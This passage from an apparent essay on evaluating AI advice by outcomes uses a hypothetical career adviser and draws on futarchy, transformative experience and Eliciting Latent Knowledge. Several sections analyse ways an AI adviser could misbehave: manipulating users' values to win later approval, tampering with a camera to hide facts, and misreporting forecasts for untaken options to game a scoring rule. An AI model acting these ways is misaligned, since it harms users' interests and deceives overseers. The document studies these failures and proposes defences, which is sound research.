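|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2,600 | Gain of £3,400 |
| £20 | £5,200 | Gain of £800 |
| £30 | £7,800 | Loss of £1,800 |

Whether the move was good or bad overall depends on whether an hour with her children is worth more or less than about £23, and measuring her pay or hours more precisely would not settle that. Anyone who calls the move good or bad overall has decided whether the money or the time mattered more, even if they refuse to put a price on time with their children.

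### Removed, postponed or multiplied

There are three views of what happens to the value judgment when people judge by outcomes: it disappears, it comes later, or it splits into several judgments.

Judging an outcome requires no new value judgment if everyone accepted a standard beforehand, as when a student only wants to pass an exam. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) suggests monetary policy as a larger example. Specialists mostly agree that they want high growth, low inflation and low unemployment, and argue about how to get them. A government could therefore adopt a formula, such as growth minus unemployment minus inflation in each of the next forty quarters, and calculate the verdict. But that formula treats a point of unemployment as exactly as bad as a point of inflation, which is a value judgment made in advance.

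The best support for the view that judgment is only postponed comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He argues in *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful. The blockchain network Optimism has used this principle to reward projects for what they have already done. In its second round, 69 voters divided 10 million of its tokens among 195 projects. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023), one voter complained that "people were not in sync on the criteria". Some voters also discussed whether to count a project's expected future value, which would again require prediction. The voters had poor data on what the projects had achieved, so some of their disagreement may have been about facts.

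The number of possible verdicts grows when the judge has to choose measures, people and dates separately. Anderson and colleagues suggest several possible measures of long-term well-being, including regret, progress towards goals and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a short questionnaire about how people rate their lives overall. Although they say their proposal does not depend on any one philosophy of well-being, a developer who trains on these measures has to decide how much each one counts. With three measures, two groups of people (users alone or whole households) and three dates, there are 18 possible verdicts on the same advice.

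Optimism's fourth round shows how much these choices can matter. In that round, 108 voters weighted 16 measures of impact, such as the fees a project's users paid and the number of new users it attracted. A formula then divided the money among 230 projects. Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* found three groups of voters. Given the same data about what the projects did, if everyone had voted like the group that favoured fees, a project in the top tenth would have received 16 times as much as the middle project. If everyone had voted like the group that wanted a more even split, it would have received 6 times as much. The actual ratio was 9.

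This third view seems the most accurate for advice about how to live. But a rater at the end of a chat already makes these choices, giving some weight to money and family, and to this year and later years, without having to say how much. Judging by outcomes makes those weights easier to see and argue about.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Hanson's paper proposes a form of government he calls futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". It gives the two questions to different people. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement, and people betting in markets would forecast which policies would raise it.

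The markets would work like this:

1. Representatives define a welfare score between 0 and 1, which officials will calculate later.
2. Someone proposes a policy.
3. In one market, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay the welfare score in pounds. The market cancels these trades if the government does not adopt the policy.
4. A second market trades the same asset but cancels the trades if the government does adopt it.
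5. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the policy becomes law.

Suppose the prices are 62p and 58p. Traders then expect a score of 0.62 with the policy and 0.58 without it, so the policy passes. If the score turns out to be 0.66, someone who bought at 62p makes 4p. Traders who know something the price does not reflect can profit from it, and their trades move the price towards the score they expect.

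Hanson calls the welfare measure GDP+. His simplest version averages the square root of national income over future years, with each year counting a few percent less than the one before. Because of the square root, income has to quadruple to double the score. Another version takes the square root of each population group's income and adds the results. An income of 100 split evenly between two groups then scores 14.1, while a 90–10 split scores 12.6. Both formulas therefore depend on a value judgment about how much extra wealth matters, and the second also depends on one about inequality.

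There is good evidence that betting can answer factual questions. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time, though the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some important areas. Futarchy also needs a forecast for the option that the government rejects. Nobody can check that forecast, because the market cancels the bets on the rejected option.

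In 2025 Optimism tried futarchy on a small scale. Forecasters estimated how much a grant to each of 23 projects would increase the value of assets deposited on a group of linked blockchains. The five projects with the highest forecasts received grants, and Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* compared them with the choices of its usual grants council. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* reports that after about three months the forecasters' choices had gained more than the council's, but only because of one unusually successful project that the council had narrowly rejected.

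A critic quoted in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* objected that deposits were "not a good proxy for grant effectiveness", because some projects attracted deposits but used their grants inefficiently. The critic was preparing the council's next budget, so had a stake in the comparison. But the objection is about what the grants were for, so a larger trial would not resolve it.

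A developer could divide the work in a similar way for the career adviser. The user would say how much she values money, time and interesting work, and the adviser would forecast how much of each she would get from each option.

### Objections to fixing the measure in advance

Putting everything people care about into one formula seems hard. Hanson answers that representatives could start with national income as the formula and improve the formula gradually. Anyone who wanted a change would point to real or imagined choices where the new formula gave a better answer than the old one. This is a sensible method, but it relies on people's judgments about particular cases to correct the formula.

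A second worry is that easily measured values will crowd out the rest, as when schools teach to the test. Hanson thinks this comparison fails because traders only forecast the score, while teachers can change their teaching to raise it. Representatives could therefore also include rough measures, such as expert rankings of how beautiful city centres are. But the career adviser is more like the teacher, since it can steer users towards whatever its developer scores.

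Optimism's fourth round suggests that people can also favor easy measures earlier, when they choose the formula. Before the round, 39% of surveyed voters said they cared more about the quality of activity on the network than its growth, and 16% said the opposite. In the vote, they gave growth measures 41% of the weight and quality measures 9%. Cervone notes that only 38 people took the survey and that voters may have changed their minds. Another possible reason for the gap is that the available quality measures were weak, and some, such as a project's novelty, were not on the ballot.

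People may also tamper with a measure once money depends on it. Hanson recommends having several independent agencies calculate the score and using the median. He notes that rich countries have kept corruption in their national income figures to a tolerable level. Betting markets have had more trouble recently, including suspected manipulation of temperature readings and threats to journalists (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*). Servan-Schreiber, who has worked with prediction markets for 25 years, argues that they do not need real money to be accurate. Running them without it would remove much of the temptation to tamper.

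The formula may also contain a mistake that nobody notices until it recommends something terrible. Hanson would therefore let a second market block a policy if traders expect the policy to lower welfare under the definition that representatives will adopt a year later. These traders would be predicting a future value judgment, so the safeguard postpones part of the judgment the formula was meant to settle in advance.

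Another economist, Tyler Cowen, doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. The user with the new job may value an hour at home at £30 because she believes her children need her there. If she learns that they are happy at an after-school club, she may lower the figure to £10. The £30 partly reflected her belief about her children, and an adviser that treated it as fixed would give her the wrong advice.

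The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz would rely much more on later judgment. In his proposed "predictocracy", markets would forecast whether later decision-makers will approve of a policy, and those decision-makers could consider things that are hard to measure. Hanson replies in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that voters' illusions can distort their view of past policies nearly as easily as their view of future ones. Outcome bias and hindsight bias give his reply some support. But a later judge can notice things that nobody thought to put in the formula, such as the accountant's pride in having taken the risk. Hanson accepts that writing an explicit formula also introduces errors, and that nobody knows whether it makes value judgments better or worse overall.

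It is also hard to decide when to fix the weights. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, voters could comment usefully on a measure only after seeing how projects scored on it. For example, some chose a logarithmic scale without clearly understanding how it would affect the rewards. But some people worried that voters who could see the scores would choose weights that favoured the projects they already liked. A developer can get most of the benefit of seeing scores without this problem by testing weights on old cases and fixing them before any results arrive for the new ones.

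### When the people affected disagree

Suppose the user values an hour of family time at £10, her husband at £20 and their daughter at £50. Two of the three think the move was a gain, so it wins a majority vote. But at their average value of £26.67 an hour, the move is a loss of £933 a year. The family has to choose between voting and averaging, and that choice is another value judgment.

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman et al., 2025) describes combining votes as uncovering the true impact of projects. This makes sense when voters disagree about facts. If they make independent errors in estimating how many people used a project, the average will usually be closer to the truth than a typical vote. But if one voter values an hour with family at £10 and another at £30, the average is only a compromise, and there may be no true figure for it to approach.

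An AI adviser can avoid some of this disagreement by applying each user's own weights to her case. This fits the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, though they admit that default settings and labels can still steer people. Denton and colleagues add that standards of well-being differ between cultures, so no default will be neutral. Using each user's own weights also does not help her husband and daughter, who have to live with the result.

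### People nobody asks

If the developer surveys only users, it gives no weight to anyone else. Anderson and colleagues note that training on users' satisfaction mostly misses effects on other people, and they suggest adding limits on harm to others.

After measuring those effects, the developer still has to decide how much they count. Suppose the user values family time at £10 an hour, so the move is worth £3,400 a year to her. Her new employer then drops a foreign supplier whose work she can do, and the supplier's owner loses £5,000 a year. Hanson suggests that a country might give people anywhere in the world 10% of the weight it gives its own citizens.

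| Weight on the supplier's loss | Total effect of the move |
|---|---|
| 0% (nobody asked) | Gain of £3,400 |
| 10% | Gain of £2,900 |
| 100% | Loss of £1,600 |

Some of those affected cannot answer a survey. Hanson suggests that national welfare might include animals, and thinks that how to treat changes in population, including births, may be among the hardest choices. Even after a few years, someone else will still have to decide what an outcome is worth to an animal or to a child not yet born.

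### Outcomes nobody knows how to judge

Seeing an outcome also helps little when it is unlike anything people have valued before. Denton and colleagues cite researchers who worry that people will ask chatbots about shared events instead of piecing the story together in conversation, and that this will change how communities remember. In twenty years, researchers might be able to measure exactly how often families still tell each other such stories, yet have no idea whether the loss was trivial or grave.

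Hanson's method of testing a formula against particular cases would not help much here, because people would have no firm judgments about the cases. A developer should list such an outcome as unvalued instead of leaving it out, which would give it a value of zero. Where possible, the developer should also introduce the change slowly, so that people have time to form an opinion of it while it is still reversible. Even then, the change may alter the values of the people who eventually judge it.

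### Why a later judgment is often easier

Outcomes can still help with value questions, because some apparent disagreements about values are really about facts. Suppose two raters both value an hour of family time at £15. One expects the user to lose five hours a week and calls the move a gain of £2,100. The other expects her to lose ten and calls it a loss of £1,800. After a year, they can see that she lost five, so they agree that the move was a gain.

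Judges often don't need exact weights. In the user's case, they only have to decide whether an hour is worth more or less than about £23. If she had gained both money and time, anyone who valued both would have called the move good. A developer can therefore report the facts and the point at which the verdict changes, and let readers apply their own weights.

The outcome may also make the value question more specific. Before the move, the user had to decide what five hours a week with her family were worth in general. Afterwards, she knows whether she lost bedtimes with her daughter or evenings when everyone was on their phones. Buterin accepts that people will still often disagree about what was useful, but thinks ordinary voting can then produce reasonably good overall judgments. A later section covers experiments on whether seeing outcomes improves ratings.

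Separating facts from values also shows a developer what to correct. Suppose the user said beforehand that an hour with her family was worth £30 to her, and the adviser recommended the move. If the sealed record shows that it expected her to lose only two hours a week, the move would have been worth £2,880 a year to her on that forecast, so the recommendation followed from it. If its forecasts of lost time are too low for many users, the developer should work on its forecasting. If it correctly forecast five hours and recommended the move anyway, it did not apply the value she had given it.

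## When the decision has changed the people who judge it

The user who moved for an extra £6,000 a year lost five hours a week with her family. Beforehand, she said an hour with them was worth £30 to her. After a year among colleagues who work late, she may put it at £10. The same move would then be a net loss of £1,800 a year by her old values and a net gain of £3,400 by her new ones. A developer who asks her only at the end of the year would record the gain.

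### When being glad is good evidence

People often make large decisions by imagining how they will look back on them. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing between a job with high pay and an eighty-hour week and one that pays less but leaves time for a family. Someone who realises they would be glad to have taken the second job seems to have a good reason to take it. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise.

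The same reasoning goes wrong for a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She can correctly predict that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, but her life would go much better if she waited, and Harman thinks she should.

Some failures are easy to explain. A drug might warp someone's perceptions so that they are happy with choices that harm them, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a wasted expedition was worthwhile. The young mother's gladness has neither fault. She may know that waiting would have given her an easier life and a wonderful child, and still reasonably prefer the child she has.

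Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, under which someone who expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse placed to judge, should have it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are meant to be true and the truth doesn't change in the meantime. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves, and that changes. The girl doesn't yet love the child, because the child doesn't exist yet.

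She would also be glad if she waited, because she would then love a child born later. Comparing how strongly she would feel in each case doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child and couldn't bear the thought of it not existing. If she stops at four, she will be only mildly glad that she did. A developer who scored family advice by how glad people later were, on a ten-point scale, would therefore give a higher score to advice to have the fifth child.

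Harman still thinks gladness is usually good evidence, because people are usually glad of a choice when it was the better one. But she says it can mislead when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from love for a particular person, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The accountant may be an example of the last case. After ten years away from the insurer, she may feel so distant from her cautious former self that she would be glad she left even if staying would have been better.

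### Asking about the other option

In *Transforming Others*, Dana Howard (2015) thinks Harman's exceptions rule out too much. Parents who insist on piano lessons expect the lessons to change what their child enjoys, but "you'll be glad I made you" can still be a fair defence.

Howard objects to looking at attitudes under only one option. She retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The son's gratitude can't justify what the father did, because the father had closed off most other lives and people tend to adapt by preferring what is still within reach. The son would also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone, and there would have been no such reason to distrust his attitude.

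Howard therefore asks what the person's attitude would be under each option, and whether that attitude would be reliable. A choice has good support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman raises a doubt about a similar rule. Love can make people glad of the worse choice, so perhaps some aversion could make them regret the better one. She leaves open whether this ever happens.

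The comparison often doesn't settle the question. Both philosophers discuss parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people access to sound. Harman thinks the implant is better for the child, but Howard doesn't accept that. If the child would grow up glad of either choice, the parents have to decide on other grounds.

A developer can make this comparison for groups of users. Suppose 80% of the users the career adviser tells to leave their jobs are later glad of what they did. If 80% of similar users it randomly tells to stay are also glad, an adviser that tossed a coin would score 80% too. If only 40% of the users told to stay are glad, the first group's 80% is much better evidence for leaving.

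### Experiences that change the person who has them

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) asks readers to imagine that all their friends have become vampires. The friends love being vampires and recommend it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. Their testimony has some value, but it reflects the preferences they have as vampires.

Paul thinks many real choices have this structure, including whether to have a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how such experiences teach people what they could only learn by having them, namely what the experience is like, and also change their core preferences or goals. So people lack some of the knowledge they need to judge the choice before they make it, and by the time they have that knowledge, they judge the choice by different values.

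Paul suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. Critics reply that people can learn more beforehand than she allows. Someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent, and anyone can find out how much sleep parents lose. Testimony can also supply probabilities. If half of new parents call childbirth miraculous, a woman expecting a baby might put her own chance of finding it so at 50%, unless she differs from them in some relevant way. An AI adviser with thousands of records could help identify which differences matter. But every report of being glad about a move comes from someone who has already moved.

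In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether a rational person should follow only her present preferences or also give some weight to the ones she expects to have. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021) applies Paul's question to social media and asks whether people's preferences before or after they become users should have priority.

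A randomised trial doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy warn that when a treatment radically changes the people who receive it, the two groups in a trial no longer match, and the results can't show this. Suppose users who were told to leave their jobs rate their lives a point higher than users who were told to stay. The trial can't distinguish whether their lives are better or they have stopped caring about the security they lost, because either could produce the same one-point difference.

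### Selecting actions for later approval

Training an AI on people's later verdicts selects for whatever actions lead to approval, including any that work by changing what those people value. Having a child also changes what parents value, but nobody designed the experience to win their approval.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and chooses a ten-second ad for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends their time making them. The viewer can look back over their own thinking and find nothing wrong with it. An AI developer who judges outcomes by what people conclude after reflection would rate this one as excellent, and an AI trained on such judgments would have no incentive to warn anyone about the ad.

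The career adviser could come to do something similar without intending to manipulate anyone. Suppose it sometimes follows up a recommendation to move with a year of messages about ambition, and these messages lower the value the user puts on an hour at home from £30 to £10.

| Option | Yearly value by her original values | Yearly value by her values a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | £0 | £0 |
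| Move | −£1,800 | −£1,800 |
| Move, with messages about ambition | −£1,800 | +£3,400 |

Judged by her original values, the best advice is to stay. Training on her later verdict would reinforce the third option.

Christiano and his co-authors mostly address a different failure, in which the judges are wrong about the facts. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond and could tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. "Eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) means getting a model to report facts like this that it knows but people can't see. The version of ELK they pursue would expose the fake camera image but not the paperclip ad. They call influence like the ad's "subtle manipulation" and look for a separate defence against it.

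In a forum post, *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK*, Jonathan Uesato argues that if the people living in a future decide whether the action that produced it was good, the highest-scoring futures will include ones where an AI has manipulated those people into approving. Solving the camera problem would not prevent this.

### Approving predicted outcomes beforehand

The remedy is to learn from outcomes but leave the verdict to people whom the action has not yet touched:

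1. The developer records what the AI did in many past cases and what followed.
2. A model learns from these records to predict the results of an action.
3. When a new decision comes up, the model predicts the results of each available action.
4. A person looks at the predictions before the AI acts and rates how good each would be.
5. The AI takes the action whose predicted results get the highest rating.

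The AI chooses the action a that maximises H(f(s, a)), where s is the present situation, f(s, a) is the predicted course of events and H is the person's rating of that course.

This partly answers Silver and Sutton's complaint about experts who score actions without seeing the consequences. The person in step 4 sees a forecast of the consequences, based on experience, and judges only how much they matter. The user could read that people like her who received the messages earned £6,000 more, lost five hours a week at home and came to care less about those hours. If she doesn't want to change in this way, she can refuse the messages or the move.

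The method depends on honest predictions, and Christiano and colleagues show why these are hard to guarantee. A developer could train a model to answer questions about its predictions, using cases simple enough for people to check. The resulting model might answer from its own predictions, or it might work out what a person watching the camera would believe and give that answer instead. Both kinds of model would give the same answers in training, but in harder cases where the camera image is fake, only the first would reveal it.

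Decoupled feedback is a judgment from someone whom the judged action has not affected. The simplest kind is given beforehand, since consequences can't influence anyone before they occur. People today, for example, can judge how good a certain future would be without having been affected by it, unlike the people living in that future. Feedback can also be decoupled after the event. A developer could ask accountants who never used the adviser to judge how its users' lives had turned out. The accountants would see real results instead of predictions, and the adviser would gain nothing by making its users easier to please.

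Unaffected judges have weaknesses too. Like the humans judging vampires in L. A. Paul's example, they may undervalue a life they have never lived. Christiano later commented that people who compare possible worlds might simply favour their own. If an adviser is very widely used, there may also be too few unaffected judges, just as there may be no comparison group.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest a way to detect manipulation that nobody understands. Before watching the paperclip ad, the viewer had no reason to prefer it to many other ads. If nearly all versions of the viewer who watched a different ad would dislike a world devoted to paperclips, the approval of the one version who likes it should count for little. A developer could test for this by randomly giving each user one of twenty wordings that look equally acceptable beforehand. If nineteen of them leave about 60% of users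 glad and one leaves 85% glad, with no difference in pay, hours or anything else the developer measures, that wording has probably changed the people judging the outcome.

But the majority of a person's possible versions can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people stay sane only in the atmosphere they are adapted to, and that most other mixtures of gases slowly drive them mad. Most possible versions of a person would then be mad, and averaging would favour the mad versions' opinion. Christiano and colleagues would let the average decide unless there is a good argument against it, for example that one version lives in the conditions closest to those people have always lived in.

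### How hindsight returns, and whether each year can vouch for the next

Asking people to approve an action beforehand works easily when it would lead to a world devoted to paperclips, because anyone can see that such a world would be absurd. Uesato points out that real futures may contain technologies, ideologies and social norms that today's judges can't make sense of. The judges may see that people in a predicted future are happy but be unable to tell whether things went well or someone manipulated those people. They may then be tempted to rank the futures by how happy their people seem, which would again let the people changed by the action decide whether it was good.

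The same thing can happen through the information that judges receive. A user who reads a forecast of her pay, hours and time with her children still has to decide what they are worth, but if she reads that 83% of people like her were glad they moved, their judgment replaces hers. In the extreme case, the model predicts only the rating that someone will give in the future. The procedure is then hindsight evaluation, even though it still looks like approval beforehand.

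Christiano agreed that merely deferring to future people brings the problem back, and that realistic futures are far too complicated for people today to judge. But he thinks nobody has to look that far ahead. A person in 2028 can judge whether life in 2029 looks good, and the person in 2029 can then judge 2030. People already do something similar when they decide how to spend tomorrow and trust themselves to choose sensibly the day after. The AI's job in the meantime is to keep people safe and give them time to become wiser. He called the process "a bit scary", but no worse than how people already steer their lives.

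*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a version with steps of about a day. A person chooses which of their possible selves tomorrow should decide next, that self chooses among the possible selves of the following day, and so on. Because each person compares possible futures other than their own, an AI should not be able to raise its score by making the people in one future easy to satisfy.

Small errors can still accumulate. Suppose the value that the user puts on an hour with her family falls by 5% a year. It never falls by more than £1.50 in one year, so each year she might approve of the value she will hold a year later. But it drops below £23 in the sixth year, which is enough to reverse the judgement of her move, and below £10 in the twenty-second. If the value were equally likely to rise or fall by 5% each year, the typical change after 22 years would be only about a quarter.

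Christiano and colleagues accept that the process could go wrong, but regard this as a risk of ordinary life. That seems right for changes that happen by chance. But an AI that benefits from a particular change could push people the same way every year, and each yearly check might miss it. Christiano himself would prefer people to decide beforehand which influences they want to be open to. He concedes that this is difficult because people's views develop largely through other people, who often compete with one another. Showing people each year the values they held at the start, as recorded then, would also help them notice slow changes.

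### Which self should decide

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models a person whose preferences change over time and an AI whose actions can affect those changes. It shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they don't want.

Any alternative needs a rule for whose preferences count. Suppose the user values an hour at home at £30 in the first year after her move, £20 in the second and £10 in the third.

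| Whose values count | Verdict on the three years |
|---|---|
| Her first-year self | Loss of £5,400 |
| Her third-year self | Gain of £10,200 |
| Each year's self, for that year | Gain of £2,400 |
| All three, each with a veto | Reject the move |

Using only the earliest values protects her from manipulation, but it also prevents her from learning. Under that rule, a child who hates the piano could never be right to take lessons. Using only the latest values lets the paperclip ad succeed. A compromise is to let each year's self judge her own year, but an AI can still raise the total by changing her sooner. If her figure had fallen to £10 immediately, the verdict would have been a gain of £10,200. Giving every self a veto removes most of the incentive to change her, but it also rules out almost anything that would alter a person's outlook, including many good jobs.

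Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious. They also find that it matters how long a period an AI optimises over. Suppose the messages about ambition annoy the user enough to lower the adviser's first-year score by the equivalent of £4,000, but improve the user's verdict by £5,200 in every later year. An adviser scored on one year would lose by sending them, while one scored on ten years would gain £42,800. Short horizons therefore offer some protection, but they miss late results.

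### How far AI can move people's opinions

How much this matters depends on how strongly AI can influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

Slow, hidden influence looks much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

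The small covert effect is only partly reassuring about scenarios like the paperclip ad. The chatbot argued about one policy, only when the subject came up, and people may already have had views on it. Training on later approval would try many messages and keep the ones that worked. Kirk and colleagues also found that warm chatbots increased people's interest in having an AI companion.

The large open effect may matter more for a career adviser, because users ask it to tell them what to do. In the earlier example, good advice left 70% of users satisfied and bad advice 50%. If an adviser could shift how its users judge their own lives by 21 points, its bad advice would look as good as another adviser's good advice. But nobody has shown that opinions about a job are as easy to change as opinions about a policy, and an argument can't easily outweigh someone's daily experience of hating her work.

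### False expectations and altered values

Liang and colleagues treat hindsight as a protection against misleading AI, while Uesato treats it as an opportunity for manipulation. Both can be right, because they address different errors. A user who rates advice at the end of the chat may expect a salary she will never get, and a year later she will know the real figure from her payslips. She will have no comparable evidence to correct a change in how much she cares about salary.

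| Who judges | Main danger |
|---|---|
| The user, at the end of the chat | False expectations about the results |
| The user, after the results | Values that the advice or its results have changed |
| An unaffected person, from predicted results | Wrong or misleading predictions |
| An unaffected person, from real results | Not knowing what the life is like |

Changed values hardly matter for a question such as whether a repair worked, and there the user's later verdict is the best of the four. They matter most for advice about family, work or faith, where the choice can alter what a person cares about.

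Although the user at the end of the chat judges before the results are known, the conversation may already have changed her values. One open conversation was enough to produce the 21-point shift. The sealed record should therefore contain the values she stated before the adviser said anything.

If her answer has changed a year later, the developer can try to find out why. Suppose she says it's because her children are happy at their after-school club. The developer can describe children like hers to similar parents who haven't moved, and ask them what they think an hour is worth. If their figure also falls from £30 to about £10, the new fact probably explains her change of mind. If it stays near £30, the adviser may have persuaded her, or the new job may have changed her. She may also have learned something about her life that nobody could have explained to her beforehand, and a survey of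 people who never moved can't rule that out.

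## Rewarding an adviser when only the chosen option is observed

Asking people to approve predicted outcomes before an AI acts works only if the predictions are honest. The usual way to encourage honest predictions is to score them against what happens. But if the accountant leaves the insurer, nobody sees how she would have done had she stayed, so the developer can score only what the adviser told her about leaving. That can give the adviser a reason to mislead her about staying.

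### The Brier score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. *Forecasting* (2020) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who proposed a rule for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

loss = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% loses 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected loss is

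q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects how unpredictable the event is, and a weather forecaster cannot change it. The other term is zero only if p = q. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 60% therefore expects a loss of 0.24 from forecasting 60% and 0.33 from forecasting 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest forecast always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and some developers use it to train forecasting models, as a later section describes.

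All this assumes that the forecast does not affect which event the forecaster is scored on. A career adviser's forecasts often do.

### How the score can reward bad advice

Suppose a user wants to be earning her living from music in two years. Option A, auditioning for orchestras, works for 5% of players like her, while option B, teaching, works for 60%. The adviser knows both figures and gives her a forecast for each option. She takes whichever has the higher forecast, and the developer scores the adviser on that option alone.

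| Adviser's forecasts | Option she takes | Her chance of success | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5%, B 60% (honest) | B | 60% | 0.24 |
| A 5%, B 0% | A | 5% | 0.0475 |
| A 61%, B 60% | A | 5% | 0.36 |

The adviser cuts its expected loss by 80% by understating her chances in teaching, which steers her into near-certain failure. It isn't penalized for this lie because she never tries teaching, whereas if it exaggerated her chances with an orchestra, she would try that and the forecast would be scored against the result.

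The developer would struggle to notice this, because about 5% of the users who audition succeed, as forecast. Comparing the sealed forecasts with the results would make this adviser look excellent.

The score rewards predictable options, whether they usually succeed or usually fail. An option that succeeded 95% of the time would also give an expected loss of 0.0475. Staying in a secure job is usually more predictable than moving, so an adviser trained on this score would probably tell too many people to stay.

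*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways an AI could come to behave like this. The AI might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score highest. A model trained only on past events could also start behaving this way after release, once its forecasts can influence what happens.

Human traders have the same incentive in the markets that Hanson proposed for choosing policies, which cancel all bets on the rejected option. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company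 chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she profits from correcting the solar forecast.

### What no scoring rule can do

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that replacing the Brier score with another symmetric rule (one that treats success and failure alike) would not help. Hudson explains that if the user always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric rule can ensure both that she gets the best option and that its forecast is honest. A symmetric rule that rewards accuracy gives higher expected scores for near-certain outcomes, whether they are successes or failures.

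Even an asymmetric rule cannot make the adviser strictly prefer honesty about every option. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, note that this holds for any fixed way of turning forecasts into a single choice. If the user is certain not to try an option, there will be no result to score its forecast against.

### Giving every option some chance

Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper rule does exist if every option always has some chance of being taken. The recipe in Chen and colleagues is to score the forecast for the option taken, then divide the score by the probability of taking it. If φ(a) is the probability of taking option a, and L(a) is the expected Brier loss on its forecast, the adviser's expected loss is

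Σ φ(a) × L(a)/φ(a) = Σ L(a), summed over all the options

The probabilities cancel, as they did when we reweighted an adviser's past decisions, so the adviser's expected loss is the same as if the user had tried every option. The adviser therefore gains nothing by influencing her choice.

Suppose she takes the option with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. An honest adviser's expected loss is 0.24 for teaching plus 0.0475 for auditioning, or 0.2875 in total. If the adviser instead forecasts 0% for teaching, she will nearly always audition, but its expected loss for teaching still rises to 0.6 and its total to 0.6475.

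Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless it counts for correspondingly more when it is marked.

The price is that some users get the worse option, and that rare results count enormously.

| Chance of taking the option with the lower forecast | Users who succeed | Multiplier on that option's score | Standard deviation of an honest adviser's loss |
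|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 2 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 10 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 59.45% | 100 | 2.0 |

At 1%, an honest adviser usually loses less than 0.4. But in one case in 2,000, the user auditions and succeeds, and the adviser loses about 90. Measuring its average loss as precisely as at 50% takes about 30 times as many cases.

The method works in simulations. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, had learning programs take turns forecasting which of two urns was the desirable kind, each using private clues. With random choice and divided scores, the programs soon learned to report accurately. When the urn with the highest forecast was always chosen, they learned to manipulate each other, though the resulting choices were often surprisingly good.

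When forecasters take turns, choosing an option at random without the right scoring can make matters worse. Chen and Kash give an example in which a trader agrees with the market that one option has an 80% chance of success and the other 70%. She profits most by changing both forecasts to 75%, so the decision-maker can no longer tell from the forecasts which option is better.

The random draw is hard to accept for a career choice. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit themselves to taking a bad option at random, and may not know the exact probability that they will take it. A developer can randomise what its adviser recommends, but not what the user then does. Even a 1% chance of taking the worse option may be too much when the decision is irreversible. The method suits small, frequent choices, such as which practice exercise a tutor sets next.

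### Paying the adviser when the user does well

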